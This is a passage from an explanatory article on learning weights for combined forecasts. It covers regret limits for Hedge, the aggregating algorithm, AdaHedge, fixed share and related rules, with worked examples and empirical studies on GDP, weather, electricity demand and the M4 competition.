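With η = 1/2, the regret is at most 2 ln N, however many questions there are. György, Linder and Lugosi (2011) give this result in *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* for all losses with the same property, called exp-concavity.

Here is the rule with η = 1/2 on the four-question example.

| Question | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Forecast | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
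| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.700 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.351 | 0.311 | 0.337 | 0.478 | 0.228 |
| 3 | 0.338 | 0.357 | 0.304 | 0.576 | 0.180 |
| 4 | 0.368 | 0.367 | 0.265 | 0.364 | 0.132 |
| **Total** | | | | | **0.630** |

Equal weights also lose 0.630, because the rule learns almost nothing from four questions. By question 4, C has lost more than twice as much as either of the others but still has over a quarter of the weight. The first update did harm because it moved weight away from B just before B gave by far the best forecast on question 2. The limit of 2 ln 3, about 2.2, is not useful here, since answering 0.5 to all four questions loses only 1.00.

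#### The aggregating algorithm

Vovk's aggregating algorithm uses the same kind of weights but does not simply average the forecasts. Before each question it works out, for each possible outcome y, the number

g(y) = −(1/η) ln(weighted average of exp(−η × loss if y happens)).

It then gives a forecast that loses no more than g(y), whichever outcome y happens. If such a forecast always exists, the loss is called mixable, and the regret is again at most (ln N)/η. The advantage is that η can be larger. *Online Learning with Continuous Ranked Probability Score* (2019) gives η = 2 as the largest value for squared error on yes/no questions, which lowers the limit to (ln N)/2. The forecast is then 1/2 + (g(0) − g(1))/2.

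On question 1, A, B and C said 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7. With equal weights and η = 2, g(1) is 0.107 and g(0) is 0.467. The algorithm forecasts 0.680, slightly below the average of 0.7. It loses 0.103 if the event happens and 0.462 if it does not, within the limits g(1) and g(0). Over all four questions the algorithm loses 0.680, more than equal weighting does, so a stronger limit does not ensure a lower loss on every record.

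Vovk and Zhdanov proved that no rule can guarantee a lower limit when forecasts are scored with the version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors for every outcome, including on questions with more than two possible outcomes. On that scale the best limit is ln N, which for yes/no questions equals (ln N)/2 on the modern scale. In their test on football matches, the algorithm was never more than 1.16 behind the best bookmaker so far, against a limit of 2.08. Follow-the-leader fell up to 2.80 behind and the simple average up to 2.54.

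*Online Learning* (2019), a textbook, proves that the plain distance between p and y is not mixable. If two equally weighted forecasters say 0 and 1, then g(0) and g(1) are both 0.283 when η = 2. Under squared error, a forecast of 0.5 loses 0.25 whichever outcome occurs, which is below 0.283. Under the plain distance, every forecast loses at least 0.5 for one of the two outcomes. A smaller η raises g, but never to 0.5. *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014) credits Vovk with showing that, in general, a limit on regret that doesn't grow with the number of questions is possible only for mixable losses.

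#### Log loss

For log loss, η = 1 works with an ordinary weighted average. Multiplying a weight by exp(−loss) then multiplies it by the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, which is Bayes' rule. The combined forecast is therefore a Bayesian mixture, and its regret is at most ln N.

The probability that the mixture gives to the whole series of outcomes is the plain average of the probabilities that the N forecasters give to it. That average is at least 1/N of the best forecaster's probability, so the mixture's total log loss exceeds the best forecaster's by at most ln N. This limit holds even though log loss can be arbitrarily large. A forecaster who gives a probability of 0 to something that happens has a weight of 0 from then on, and the mixture depends only on the others.

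The table gives the limits for 10 forecasters.

| Rule and loss | Limit on total regret | Per question, T = 100 | Per question, T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge, any loss between 0 and 1 | √(T ln N / 2) | 0.107 | 0.0107 |
| Weighted average with η = 1/2, squared error | 2 ln N = 4.6 | 0.046 | 0.0005 |
| Bayesian mixture, log loss | ln N = 2.3 | 0.023 | 0.0002 |
| Aggregating algorithm, squared error | (ln N)/2 = 1.15 | 0.012 | 0.0001 |

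#### Forecasts of quantities

These squared-error limits assume that all forecasts and outcomes lie between 0 and 1. *Mixability of Integral Losses* (2019) gives the general version for any range of width R, where the aggregating algorithm can use η = 2/R² and the limit becomes R²(ln N)/2. For ten forecasters and weekly sales between 0 and 1,000, the limit is about 1.15 million. If forecasts typically miss by 20, the squared error is 400 per question, so the limit equals the total loss on about 2,900 questions.

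The limit can depend on the largest error anyone makes instead of the whole range, in which case it is 2 ln N times the square of that error. If nobody ever misses by more than 100 sales, this is about 46,000, or 115 questions' worth of loss. But *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* (2025) points out that this version requires knowing the largest error in advance. Where extreme outcomes occasionally occur, the largest error also tends to grow as the record gets longer. The paper gives an example in which the limit grows in proportion to the number of questions, and presents another algorithm whose limit on the same data grows only with the logarithm of that number.

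### Setting the learning rate

For losses that are not mixable, the best η depends on the number of questions, which people rarely know in advance. György and colleagues describe a simple remedy, lowering the learning rate as the record grows by using η = 2√(ln N / t) on question t. The limit on regret is then √(T ln N) for every T. With ten forecasters and 100 questions, it is 15.2, compared with 10.7 when η is set for a known T.

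This learning rate is still cautious on easy data. In Hedge's proof, the term ηT/8 allows for the worst case in every round, but the actual waste is often much smaller. De Rooij and colleagues measure it as the gap between hₜ and the aggregating algorithm's g, evaluated at the actual outcome. The gap is zero if all the forecasters lose the same amount, and close to zero once nearly all the weight is on one of them.

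Their AdaHedge algorithm adds up these gaps and sets η to ln N divided by their total. It begins as follow-the-leader and becomes more cautious only as the gaps accumulate. It needs to know neither the number of questions nor the range of the losses. If losses are between 0 and 1, its regret is at most

2√(L*(T − L*) ln N / T) + (16/3) ln N + 2.

AdaHedge's limit is low when the best forecaster loses little. If the best of ten forecasters loses only 100 over 10,000 questions, the limit is about 45, compared with 107 for Hedge.

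AdaHedge can become too cautious. A few difficult early rounds lower η, which spreads the weight more evenly. This makes later gaps larger, and they lower η again. On the weather sequence in which "rain" always stays ahead, its regret came close to the worst-case limit. When de Rooij and colleagues gave two forecasters total losses of 492 and 508 over 1,000 rounds, AdaHedge's regret was still growing at the end. With totals of 468 and 532, the weights settled on the better forecaster and the regret stopped growing.

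Running Hedge on top of follow-the-leader and AdaHedge would not solve this, because combining them could add more regret than either method has on its own. De Rooij and colleagues proposed FlipFlop, which alternates between the two. It switches whenever the total gap in one mode becomes too large compared with the total in the other. Its regret is at most 5.64 times follow-the-leader's regret, plus 4.64. It also has a worst-case limit like AdaHedge's, with 5.64 in place of 2 and larger constants.

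### When the best forecaster changes

Exponential weights depend on each forecaster's whole record, so they can respond slowly when a different forecaster becomes the better one. Suppose forecaster F loses 0.1 less per question than G for 200 questions, and then G loses 0.1 less per question than F. With η = 2, G's weight has fallen to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ after the first 200 questions, and G needs another 200 to draw level.

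Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, proposed the solution now known as fixed share. After each ordinary update, the rule takes a small share α of every weight and divides the total equally among all N forecasters. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, write the new weight as α/N + (1 − α)v, where v is the weight after the ordinary update. With α = 0.01, G's weight would never fall below about 0.027, and G would overtake F about 16 questions after the change.

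The benchmark is now the best sequence of forecasters with at most k switches. For the aggregating algorithm's forecasts with fixed share, the regret against it is at most

(1/η) × [ln N + k ln(N/α) + (T − 1 − k) ln(1/(1 − α))].

With 10 forecasters, 1,000 questions, five switches, η = 2 and α = 0.005, the regret bound is 22.6, or 0.023 per question. With no switches and no sharing, the total would be 1.15.

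Most of this extra loss is unavoidable for this kind of argument. Treating every sequence with at most five switches as a separate forecaster gives about 5 × 10¹⁸ forecasters and a limit of 21.5, which is half the logarithm of that number. Fixed share achieves almost the same limit with only ten weights. The same calculation shows why nobody can promise to match the best choice per question in hindsight. With no restriction on switching, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences, so the limit would be 1.15 per question, but no forecast can lose more than 1 on a question.

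Someone has to choose α, and the best value depends on how often the best forecaster changes. György and colleagues describe versions that lower α over time but have somewhat higher regret. For losses that are not mixable, the limit on regret is much weaker. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) gives a limit that grows roughly with the square root of the product of the number of questions and the number of stretches between switches.

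### Forecasters who skip questions

The rules so far assume that every forecaster answers every question, but people seldom do. In *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, Freund, Schapire and colleagues use the term "specialist" for a forecaster that may skip questions. A specialist is "awake" when it answers and "asleep" when it does not. One of their examples is a program that sorts news articles by topic, in which each specialist responds to a single word and is awake only when that word appears.

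Their method averages only the awake forecasters' predictions, rescaling those forecasters' weights to add up to 1. After the outcome, it updates their weights in the usual way but keeps the combined total the same, and it leaves the sleepers' weights unchanged. Suppose three forecasters have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the third skips a question. The other two give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, so the combined forecast is (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4)/0.8, or about 0.71. If the event happens, a Bayesian mixture changes their weights to about 0.63 and 0.17, which still add up to 0.8, and the third forecaster's weight stays at 0.2.

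*Sleeping Experts*, a set of lecture slides from Royal Holloway, University of London, explains this as letting the sleeping expert follow the awake ones. A forecaster who agreed with the combined forecast would have the same loss as the rule, so the gap between their total losses would not change.

The benchmark has to change too, because the forecaster with the lowest total loss might simply have answered the fewest questions. The limit compares the rule's loss with each forecaster's loss on only the questions that forecaster answered. Under log loss, the rule's total on those questions exceeds the forecaster's by at most ln N, for each of the N forecasters. This comparison is fair, but the limit is loose for people who rarely answer. With ten forecasters, it is 0.115 per question for someone who answered 20 questions.

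### Learning weights for a logarithmic pool

The Bayesian mixture is a linear pool. Learning the weights of a logarithmic pool in the same way would be useful, but Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) show in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* that this is impossible without some assumption about the forecasters.

Their example has two forecasters and T questions. The rule sets its weights before it sees the forecasts, and at least one forecaster gets a weight of 1/2 or more. On question 1, that forecaster gives the actual outcome a probability of e⁻ᵀ, and the other gives it 1/2. The logarithmic pool then loses about T/2 or more. The other forecaster is perfect on every later question, so the rule can't make up the difference. A linear pool with equal weights would have lost less than 1.4 on question 1, because the forecast of 1/2 keeps the average above 1/4.

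Neyman and Roughgarden avoid the problem by assuming that every forecaster is calibrated. A calibrated forecaster who gives something a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ is almost never wrong about it, so the opponent can hardly ever use this trick. The opponent can still choose how the forecasts relate to one another and to the outcome. Their algorithm starts with equal weights and, after each question, moves them a small step in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Its regret is measured against the best set of weights for the pool in hindsight, a benchmark at least as strict as the best single forecaster. The expected regret grows no faster than √T log T, so the regret per question shrinks towards zero.

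The result assumes that the forecasters are calibrated, but it still holds if no forecaster ever understates the probability of an outcome by more than a constant factor. Neyman and Roughgarden argue that calibration is a reasonable assumption for neural networks trained on log loss, citing studies that found them calibrated. The assumption is harder to defend for a pool that includes people who sometimes assign zero probability to events that then happen.

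### What the limits do and do not promise

A rule with low regret against a pool of poor forecasters can still be a poor forecaster itself. Suppose the best of ten forecasters loses 0.30 per question over 1,000 yes/no questions. The aggregating algorithm is guaranteed to lose at most about 301 in total, but always answering 0.5 would lose only 250.

The limit applies when N forecasters all answer the same yes/no questions, and the rule sees their forecasts before giving its own and learns each outcome before the next question. The rule's total squared error is then at most the best forecaster's total plus (ln N)/2. This is true after every question, whatever the outcomes and whether or not the forecasters are skilled, honest or independent.

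Even with this limit, the rule can have a higher loss than the equal-weight average, as it did on the four-question example. The limit covers the whole record, not each part of it, so the rule can do much worse than the best forecaster over a particular month. It doesn't cover regret against the best fixed mix of forecasters, which needs other algorithms, or outcomes that arrive late. Because it is an upper limit, the actual regret can be far below it or even negative.

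Adding better members to the pool answers the objection about poor pools and raises the limit only slightly. In the example, adding a forecaster who always says 0.5 raises the limit from 1.15 to 1.20, and the rule's total loss can then be at most about 251. The equal-weight average can be added in the same way, and the rule will then finish at most 1.2 behind either the average or the best of the original ten.

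A larger pool makes it riskier to select a past winner, but the limit on the aggregating algorithm's regret grows only with the logarithm of the pool's size. With 1,000 forecasters, the limit is 3.45, or 0.003 per question over 1,000 questions. Over 20 questions, it is 0.17 per question, which is more than the difference in score between always answering 0.5 and always giving the actual outcome a probability of 0.7.

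## When an ensemble comes close to the hindsight best

A limit on regret is not much use if it is larger than any regret that could occur, and some ensembles have far less regret than their limits allow. Seven conditions largely determine how close an ensemble comes to the hindsight best, and whether it can do better. Studies of weather, electricity demand and economic growth give some idea of how much each condition matters.

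### Matching the best member or the best mix

In 2004, the statistician Yuhong Yang distinguished two goals for combining forecasters. Combining for adaptation tries to match the best forecaster in the pool without knowing which one it is. Combining for improvement tries to beat every forecaster in the pool by finding the best mix of them. Improvement can gain more, but it needs a much longer record, because ten forecasters can be mixed in infinitely many ways, whereas there are only ten candidates for the best forecaster.

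Dhanuka, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *AdaWeather*, put a figure on the price of improvement by extending the aggregating algorithm to compete with the best fixed mix in hindsight. Their rule works as follows:

1. Treat every possible set of weights as a forecaster in its own right, and give all these mixes the same weight at the start.
2. When the outcome is known, multiply each mix's weight by exp(−η × loss), as Hedge does with single forecasters.
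3. Use the aggregating algorithm's formula to turn the weighted mixes into one forecast.

Nobody can track infinitely many mixes, so in practice they draw 1,000 at random at the start and use those throughout. Their loss is the continuous ranked probability score. If N forecasters predict a quantity that always lies between a and b, the rule uses η = 2/(b − a), and its regret against the best fixed mix is at most

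(b − a)(N − 1)/2 × ln T + C,

where C does not depend on the number of questions T. The proof assumes that the rule uses every possible mix, not a sample of them.

The logarithm of T comes from how the starting weight is spread over the mixes. A rule of this kind has a regret against any candidate of at most ln(1/s)/η, where s is the candidate's share of the starting weight. Each of N forecasters has a share of 1/N, which gives the limit of (ln N)/η. There are infinitely many mixes, so any single one has a share of zero, but the mixes very close to the best one together have a positive share and lose almost as little as it does. Over T questions, their distance from the best mix must be proportional to 1/T to keep their total extra loss small. N weights that sum to 1 can vary in N − 1 directions, so this group's share is proportional to 1/T^(N−1), and ln(1/s) grows as (N − 1) ln T.

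The table compares the two goals for ten forecasters and a range of 1, ignoring the constant C.

| Benchmark | Limit, T = 100 | Per question | Limit, T = 10,000 | Per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single forecaster | 1.15 | 0.012 | 1.15 | 0.0001 |
| Best fixed mix | 20.7 | 0.21 | 41.4 | 0.004 |

With ten forecasters, guaranteeing a regret of no more than 0.01 per question takes about 115 questions against the best single forecaster and about 3,700 against the best mix. Adding an eleventh forecaster hardly changes the limit on total regret against the best single forecaster, but it raises the limit against the best mix by half the natural logarithm of the number of questions, which is 2.3 after 100 questions.

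Aiming for improvement is worthwhile only if the best mix is much better than the best member, which nobody knows in advance. Wei Qian, Craig Rolling, Gang Cheng and Yang proposed AI-AFTER, which uses the past record to choose the more appropriate goal and combines the forecasts accordingly. It builds on Yang's earlier AFTER method, which weights forecasters exponentially by their past errors, much as Hedge does. The same group had also suggested treating the plain average as one more candidate.

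### Enough resolved questions for the size of the pool

An ensemble that learns its weights needs more questions as its pool grows, and more still if the best two forecasters are nearly equal. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li, in *From Many Models, One*, prove limits that depend on Δ, the gap between the expected losses of the best forecaster and the runner-up. Suppose that losses lie between 0 and 1, and that each round's losses are independent of earlier rounds and follow the same distribution. Hedge with the learning rate η = 2√(ln N / t) on question t then has an expected regret of at most

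(5 ln N + 25)/Δ,

however many questions there are. Follow-the-leader has a similar limit under the same conditions, although it has no useful limit against an opponent. After roughly 8 ln N/Δ² questions, the best forecaster has almost certainly pulled ahead. The weights on the others then shrink so fast that later questions add almost nothing to the regret.

These limits are loose. With ten forecasters and a gap of 0.1, the limit is 365, which is lower than the ordinary limit of √(T ln N) only after about 58,000 questions. In simulations, Ballarin and colleagues found that actual regret rose as the gap shrank, but by much less than the limits allow. They also proved weaker versions of the limits for losses that depend on earlier losses, as errors in economic forecasts often do.

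Their test on real data fails this first condition badly, with 1,000 forecasters and only 48 questions. They forecast quarterly growth in US gross domestic product from 33 monthly and daily economic and financial series. Each forecaster was an echo state network, a neural network whose internal connections are set at random and never trained. Only the last step, a regression that turns the network's state into a forecast, is fitted to data. Each new random draw gives a different model, so a large pool is easy to make.

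Ballarin and colleagues fitted the models on data from 1990 to 2007 and tested them on 2008 to 2019. They built four pools from each of four basic designs, 16 in all. The models in every pool differed in their random connections. In some pools they also differed in their leak rate (how long the network remembers past inputs), in the penalty that shrinks the regression's coefficients towards zero, or in both. The table gives the results for the most accurate basic design. A score of 1 means the same squared error as always forecasting the average growth rate of the years before 2008.

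| What varied within the pool | Plain average | Follow-the-leader | AdaHedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections only | 0.730 | 0.587 | 0.590 |
| Connections and leak rate | 0.761 | 0.484 | 0.527 |
| Connections and penalty | 0.785 | 0.470 | 0.490 |
| Connections, leak rate and penalty | 0.832 | 0.465 | 0.484 |

A simple regression of growth on the previous quarter's growth scored 0.758. AdaHedge beat both it and the plain average in all 16 pools, and follow-the-leader beat both in 14. In the other two pools, only the connections and the penalty varied.

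No proven limit on regret explains this result. With N = 1,000 forecasters, the limit (5 ln N + 25)/Δ is at least 59, but regret over 48 questions with losses between 0 and 1 can't exceed 48. The result also differs from the usual finding, known as the forecast combination puzzle, that learned weights do worse than equal ones. A long record is therefore sufficient for low regret but not necessary, and the explanation for this pool has to come from the other conditions.

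### A curved loss

An ensemble has an advantage under a curved loss because disagreement among its members lowers the loss of their average. Dhanuka and colleagues prove a version of the spread identity for the continuous ranked probability score. The loss of a fixed mix equals the weighted mean of its members' losses minus a measure of how far apart their forecasts are. That measure is half the sum, over all pairs of members, of the product of their weights and the squared difference between their forecasts.

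Dhanuka and colleagues tested their rule on air temperature two metres above the ground across India, forecast 12 to 72 hours ahead in 12-hour steps. Their pool had five systems that each produce a set of possible forecasts: NVIDIA's FCN3, Google's FGN and GenCast, and the ensembles of the European weather centre (ECMWF) and the Canadian weather service. They also trained a U-Net, a neural network for grid data such as images, to set each system's weight at every point on the map, and added its forecast to the pool as a sixth member. The training data covered 2019 to 2022, with 2023 used for validation and 2024 and 2025 for testing all the methods.

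| Method | Average loss, in degrees |
|---|---|
| Rule for mixes, with the U-Net in the pool | 0.503 |
| Rule for mixes, five systems only | 0.515 |
| Exponential weights on single systems | 0.537 |
| U-Net alone | 0.541 |
| FCN3, the best single system | 0.583 |
| Canadian ensemble | 0.615 |
| Equal weights | 0.699 |
| FGN | 1.015 |
| GenCast | 1.026 |
| ECMWF ensemble | 1.193 |

Because of the loss's curvature, the equal-weight average's loss was about 0.187 lower than the five systems' mean loss of 0.886. FCN3's loss was 0.303 lower than that mean, so the equal-weight average still did worse than FCN3. The rule for mixes beat FCN3 by 12%, or by 14% with the U-Net in the pool, so its regret against the best single system in hindsight was clearly negative.

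The guarantee explains little of this success. If temperatures at a given place range over 40 degrees, the limit on regret against the best mix of six members over 731 daily forecasts is about 659 plus the constant, or 0.90 per forecast, which is more than the entire loss of the equal-weight average. The limit against the best single member is about 0.05 per forecast.

The comparison between the two online rules is less certain. Exponential weights on single systems beat equal weights across the whole country, but in a separate table for ten cities they had a higher loss than equal weights in every city (1.055 against 0.885 in Delhi). The rule for mixes did well in both tables. With the U-Net, it had the lowest loss in nine of the ten cities and was 0.001 above the lowest in Hyderabad.

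Without a curved loss, an ensemble has only the weaker limit that grows with the square root of the number of questions.

### A stable ranking, or weights that follow its changes

Learned weights help only if the forecasters that did well recently keep doing well for longer than the weights take to adjust. In the GDP study, the ranking became stable quite quickly. In one pool, follow-the-leader settled on a single model within a year and never switched. By early 2009, AdaHedge had put more than 80% of its weight on 5 of the 1,000 models, and more than 30% on one of them.

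In another pool, AdaHedge's weights stayed almost equal until the middle of 2010, and the leader kept changing until the second quarter of 2012. AdaHedge scored 0.557 there, nearly as good as its 0.530 in the pool that settled early. Follow-the-leader's scores differed more between the two pools, at 0.670 in this one and 0.572 in the one that settled early.

One likely reason for the stability is that Ballarin and colleagues fitted each model before 2008 and never updated it. Another is that the test began with the financial crisis, so under squared error a model that handled 2008 and 2009 well could build a lead that others could not make up in calmer years.

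A check by Ballarin and colleagues partly supports this second reason. They capped the squared errors used to set the weights but scored the forecasts with ordinary squared error. A high cap changed the losses of follow-the-leader and AdaHedge by at most 6%. With a lower cap, the change in follow-the-leader's loss ranged from a 26% fall to a 23% rise, depending on the pool, while AdaHedge's loss changed by at most 9%. So in some pools, follow-the-leader's choice of model depended on a few extreme quarters.

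Rankings are less stable in other fields. In the Indian temperature data, the best single system varied by region and year. Fixed share lets the weights follow such changes by keeping all of them from falling close to zero. In 2013 Marie Devaine, Pierre Gaillard, Yannig Goude and Gilles Stoltz tested this approach on electricity consumption, forecasting one day ahead for every hour in Slovakia and every half hour in France. Some of their forecasters were specialists, so they adapted fixed share to allow for skipped questions. The combined forecasts had a lower mean squared error and fewer large errors. For a company that has to match supply with demand, avoiding an occasional very bad forecast can matter as much as improving the average.

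### Members whose errors differ

An ensemble gains almost nothing from combining near-identical forecasters, whatever weights it uses. Ballarin and colleagues showed this with simulated data in which 30 inputs determine the outcome. Each forecaster was a regression on a random selection of the inputs, trained on 500 periods. The table gives each method's squared error over 1,000 later test periods, divided by that of the best single forecaster in hindsight, so a figure below 1 means negative regret.

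| Pool | Plain average | Follow-the-leader | AdaHedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model has 29 of the 30 inputs | 1.001 | 1.018 | 1.003 |
| Each model has 5 of the 30 inputs | 0.976 | 1.031 | 0.990 |
| Each model has 5 inputs, plus one perfect model | 1.470 | 1.008 | 1.009 |

Models that share 29 inputs make nearly the same errors, and all three methods finish within 2% of the best model. When the models have 5 inputs each, their errors differ, and the plain average beats the best model by 2.4%.

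A forecaster can be valuable to a mix even if it is bad on its own. In the Indian temperature test, Dhanuka and colleagues left systems out of the pool to see how much the mix depended on them. It depended most on FCN3, the best system, and FGN, whose own loss was 1.015. It depended less on the Canadian ensemble, even though that was the second-best system, with a loss of 0.615. Someone choosing the pool by individual track records would have kept the Canadian ensemble and dropped FGN.

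Some of the differences between these systems may have come from constant biases. FCN3's loss rose from 0.47 for forecasts 12 hours ahead to 0.65 for forecasts 72 hours ahead, as expected, since weather further ahead is harder to predict. FGN's loss stayed between 1.00 and 1.06, and the ECMWF ensemble's between 1.18 and 1.20. Errors that barely grow with time suggest a steady difference between a system's temperatures and the record used to score them. If so, correcting each system's bias before combining might have improved the equal-weight average a good deal and reduced the gain from learning weights.

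### At least one good member

All the usual guarantees are relative to the pool, so a good ensemble needs at least one good member. One outstanding member can also change which rule is best. When Ballarin and colleagues added a perfect model to the simulated pool, the plain average's loss was 47% higher than the best model's, because the average also gave weight to all the weak models. Follow-the-leader and AdaHedge found the perfect model quickly and finished within 1% of its loss. Without the perfect model, the plain average had the lowest loss of the three.

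The GDP pools were more like the simulated pool with the perfect model, because they contained some very good models and many bad ones. The best models of the most accurate design had up to 60% less squared error than a forecast of average growth. In the pools that varied the penalty, about a fifth of the models were penalized so strongly that they forecast nearly zero every quarter. These models harmed the average but did little harm to the online rules. This explains why making the pool more varied raised the average's score from 0.730 to 0.832 and lowered follow-the-leader's from 0.587 to 0.465.

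The good models also had strengths that lasted, because Ballarin and colleagues could partly identify them before the test began. They picked one model from each pool by testing all 1,000 on data from before 2008. They rebuilt every pool 100 times to make sure the results did not depend on one lucky set of random connections.

The preselected model beat the plain average in all 16 kinds of pool, and the average's loss was 1.5% to 51% higher. Follow-the-leader and AdaHedge both had a lower average loss than the preselected model in every kind of pool. Follow-the-leader beat the preselected model in 61% to 95% of the rebuilt pools, and AdaHedge beat it in 50% to 100%. Early testing was a useful but rough guide, since the preselected model typically ranked from 6th to 311th out of 1,000 in the test period, depending on the kind of pool.

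Most studies of the combination puzzle use pools such as the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose members are too alike for learned weights to help much. A pool of 1,000 random networks, by contrast, has large and lasting differences in quality. But all the results, including those from the rebuilt pools, come from the same 48 quarters, which consist of one deep recession and a long recovery.

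### Prompt feedback

A forecaster learns more slowly if it has to make several more forecasts before finding out how the earlier ones did. *Online Learning with Optimism and Delay* (Flaspohler, Orabona and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem in subseasonal forecasting, which predicts temperature and rain or snow two to six weeks ahead. A new forecast is due every two weeks, so two or three more are due before the outcome of the first is known.

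If D outcomes are always missing, the best possible limit on regret against an opponent grows in proportion to √((D + 1)T). With three missing outcomes, the limit is about twice as high as with none. An older way to achieve this rate is to run D + 1 copies of the rule that take turns. Each copy has the outcome of its own last forecast before it makes the next, but it learns from only one in every D + 1 outcomes. With 26 forecasts a year and three missing outcomes, that is six or seven outcomes a year for each copy.

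Flaspohler and colleagues instead use a single rule that fills in the missing losses with guesses. The simplest guess for each missing loss is the most recent known one. Accurate guesses cancel much of the harm from the delay, and even with poor guesses the limit on regret still grows at the best possible rate.

Their most successful rule, DORM+, keeps a running score for each forecaster of how much better it has done than the ensemble. Forecasters with positive scores share the weight according to their scores, and the others get none. Scores never fall below zero, so a forecaster that has done badly for a long time can regain weight as soon as it starts doing well. The rule has no learning rate to set, because multiplying all the scores by the same number leaves the weights unchanged. They also adapted AdaHedge to delayed feedback, calling it AdaHedgeD.

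They tested these rules on six models for the western United States, some based on physics and some on machine learning, from 2011 to 2020. The rules started over each year. The loss was the root-mean-squared error over 514 locations, and the table gives its average over the ten years.

| Forecast | Best single model | AdaHedgeD | DORM+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precipitation, 3–4 weeks ahead | 21.973 | 21.726 | 21.675 |
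| Precipitation, 5–6 weeks ahead | 21.993 | 21.868 | 21.838 |
| Temperature, 3–4 weeks ahead | 2.253 | 2.273 | 2.247 |
| Temperature, 5–6 weeks ahead | 2.270 | 2.316 | 2.303 |

Both rules had negative regret on precipitation. In several years, including 2012, 2014 and 2020, they substantially beat that year's best model for precipitation three to four weeks ahead. DORM+ also narrowly beat the best model on temperature three to four weeks ahead, but at five to six weeks its loss was 1.5% higher than the best model's. The gains were small, at most 1.4%, but they came from records of 26 forecasts. With six forecasters and records that short, the ordinary Hedge limit on regret would be about 0.19 per forecast, even with immediate feedback and losses between 0 and 1.

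On all four tasks, DORM+ had a lower loss than the version with copies that take turns. For temperature five to six weeks ahead, its loss was 2.303, compared with 2.315 for the copies. Filling in the missing losses also worked better than leaving them out. Flaspohler and colleagues tried four kinds of guess for precipitation three to four weeks ahead, and several beat the one that assumed nothing. A second online rule that learned how to mix the four avoided the worst results in any year, but did not beat always using the most recent loss.

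How fast the weights moved mattered too. In forecasts of temperature three to four weeks ahead, a cautious rule kept its weights almost equal throughout 2020, and its regret over the ten years was usually somewhat positive. AdaHedgeD shifted its weights aggressively and had both the best and the worst years. DORM+ fell in between and had the lowest average loss. With only 26 forecasts a year, a rule that reacts quickly depends heavily on luck. Flaspohler and colleagues suspect that DORM+ also benefited from extending a rule that has low regret even against sequences that switch between models a limited number of times.

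### A realistic benchmark

How close an ensemble seems to the hindsight best also depends on the benchmark and how it was chosen. Dhanuka and colleagues wanted to measure regret against the best fixed mix in hindsight, but finding that mix for the whole map of more than 15,000 points required too much computation, so they used a patch of 80 points in northern India. On that patch, the regret of their rule grew slowly and looked logarithmic, and the version with the U-Net had the lowest regret throughout.

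A computer selected this patch as the area where the version with the U-Net beat the U-Net alone by the widest margin. Dhanuka and colleagues consider it the hardest test, because the difference between changing and fixed weights is largest there. But selecting an area by its results in the test period uses hindsight and favours their rule over the U-Net. The regret curves are therefore weak evidence about the rest of India. The countrywide averages against FCN3 and equal weights do not have this problem.

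An online rule can beat the best fixed mix if it also uses the U-Net or changes its weights at the right times, because the mix combines only the five original systems and never changes. Their claim that no online rule can be expected to beat the mix is therefore too strong.

The fairest comparison for an ensemble is often with what the same researcher could have done instead. In the GDP study, Ballarin and colleagues used about as much computing to tune one model as to build a pool of 1,000. They tried 1,681 combinations of leak rate and penalty and kept the one that did best on data from before 2008. AdaHedge, which learned weights for the pool, had a loss 26% to 35% lower than the tuned model's, depending on the basic design. The pool's plain average beat the tuned model for two of the four designs and did worse for the other two. A researcher with a fixed amount of computing would therefore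 have gained little from the pool without a rule to learn the weights.

The table lists the seven conditions, what goes wrong when each one fails and what to do about it.

| Condition | Effect when it fails | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Enough resolved questions for the size of the pool | The regret limit exceeds any possible regret, and the weights may follow luck | Aim for the best member instead of the best mix, and put the plain average in the pool |
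| A curved loss | The limit grows with the square root of the number of questions, and disagreement among members may bring no gain | Use squared error, log loss or the continuous ranked probability score if they suit the decision, and otherwise a rule such as AdaHedge |
| A stable ranking, or weights that follow its changes | The weights stay on a forecaster that is no longer the best | Use fixed share, or a rule such as DORM+ that lets poor forecasters recover |
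| Members whose errors differ | The ensemble hardly improves on its best member, whatever the weights | Add forecasters that use other data or methods, and judge them by what they add to the pool |
| At least one good member | The ensemble matches a poor benchmark | Add a better forecaster or a simple baseline |
| Prompt feedback | The limit rises by a factor of about √(D + 1) | Fill in the missing losses with a guess instead of splitting the record between copies |
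| A realistic benchmark | A good rule looks bad, or a lucky one looks good | Compare with the best single forecaster over the whole period, and with a choice someone could have made in advance |

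## Evidence from business, economic and epidemic forecasts

Forecasters in business, economics and public health differ widely in how many past outcomes they can learn from. A large retailer has daily sales records for tens of thousands of products. A quarterly economic survey gives four outcomes a year for each variable, and a new epidemic starts with no record. Combined forecasts have done well in all three fields, but learned weights have beaten simple averages mainly where there were many past outcomes.

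### The M4 competition

The best-known tests on business data are the M competitions, open contests that the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis started in 1982. Contestants in M4, held in 2018, had to forecast 100,000 series, from hourly to yearly. According to *The M4 Competition* (2018), 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical methods. The winner, Slawek Smyl, merged a neural network with exponential smoothing, which gives recent values more weight than old ones. His percentage error was almost 10% lower than the error of the competition's combination benchmark, a plain average of three kinds of exponential smoothing.

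The runner-up, *FFORMA* (Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2018), combined nine simple methods using weights learned from a large collection of other series. The researchers described each series by features such as the strength of its trend and seasonality. They then trained a model to turn these features into nine weights, so that the weighted forecasts had the lowest average loss over the whole collection. The model can set the weights for a new series from its features alone, without past forecasts for that series.

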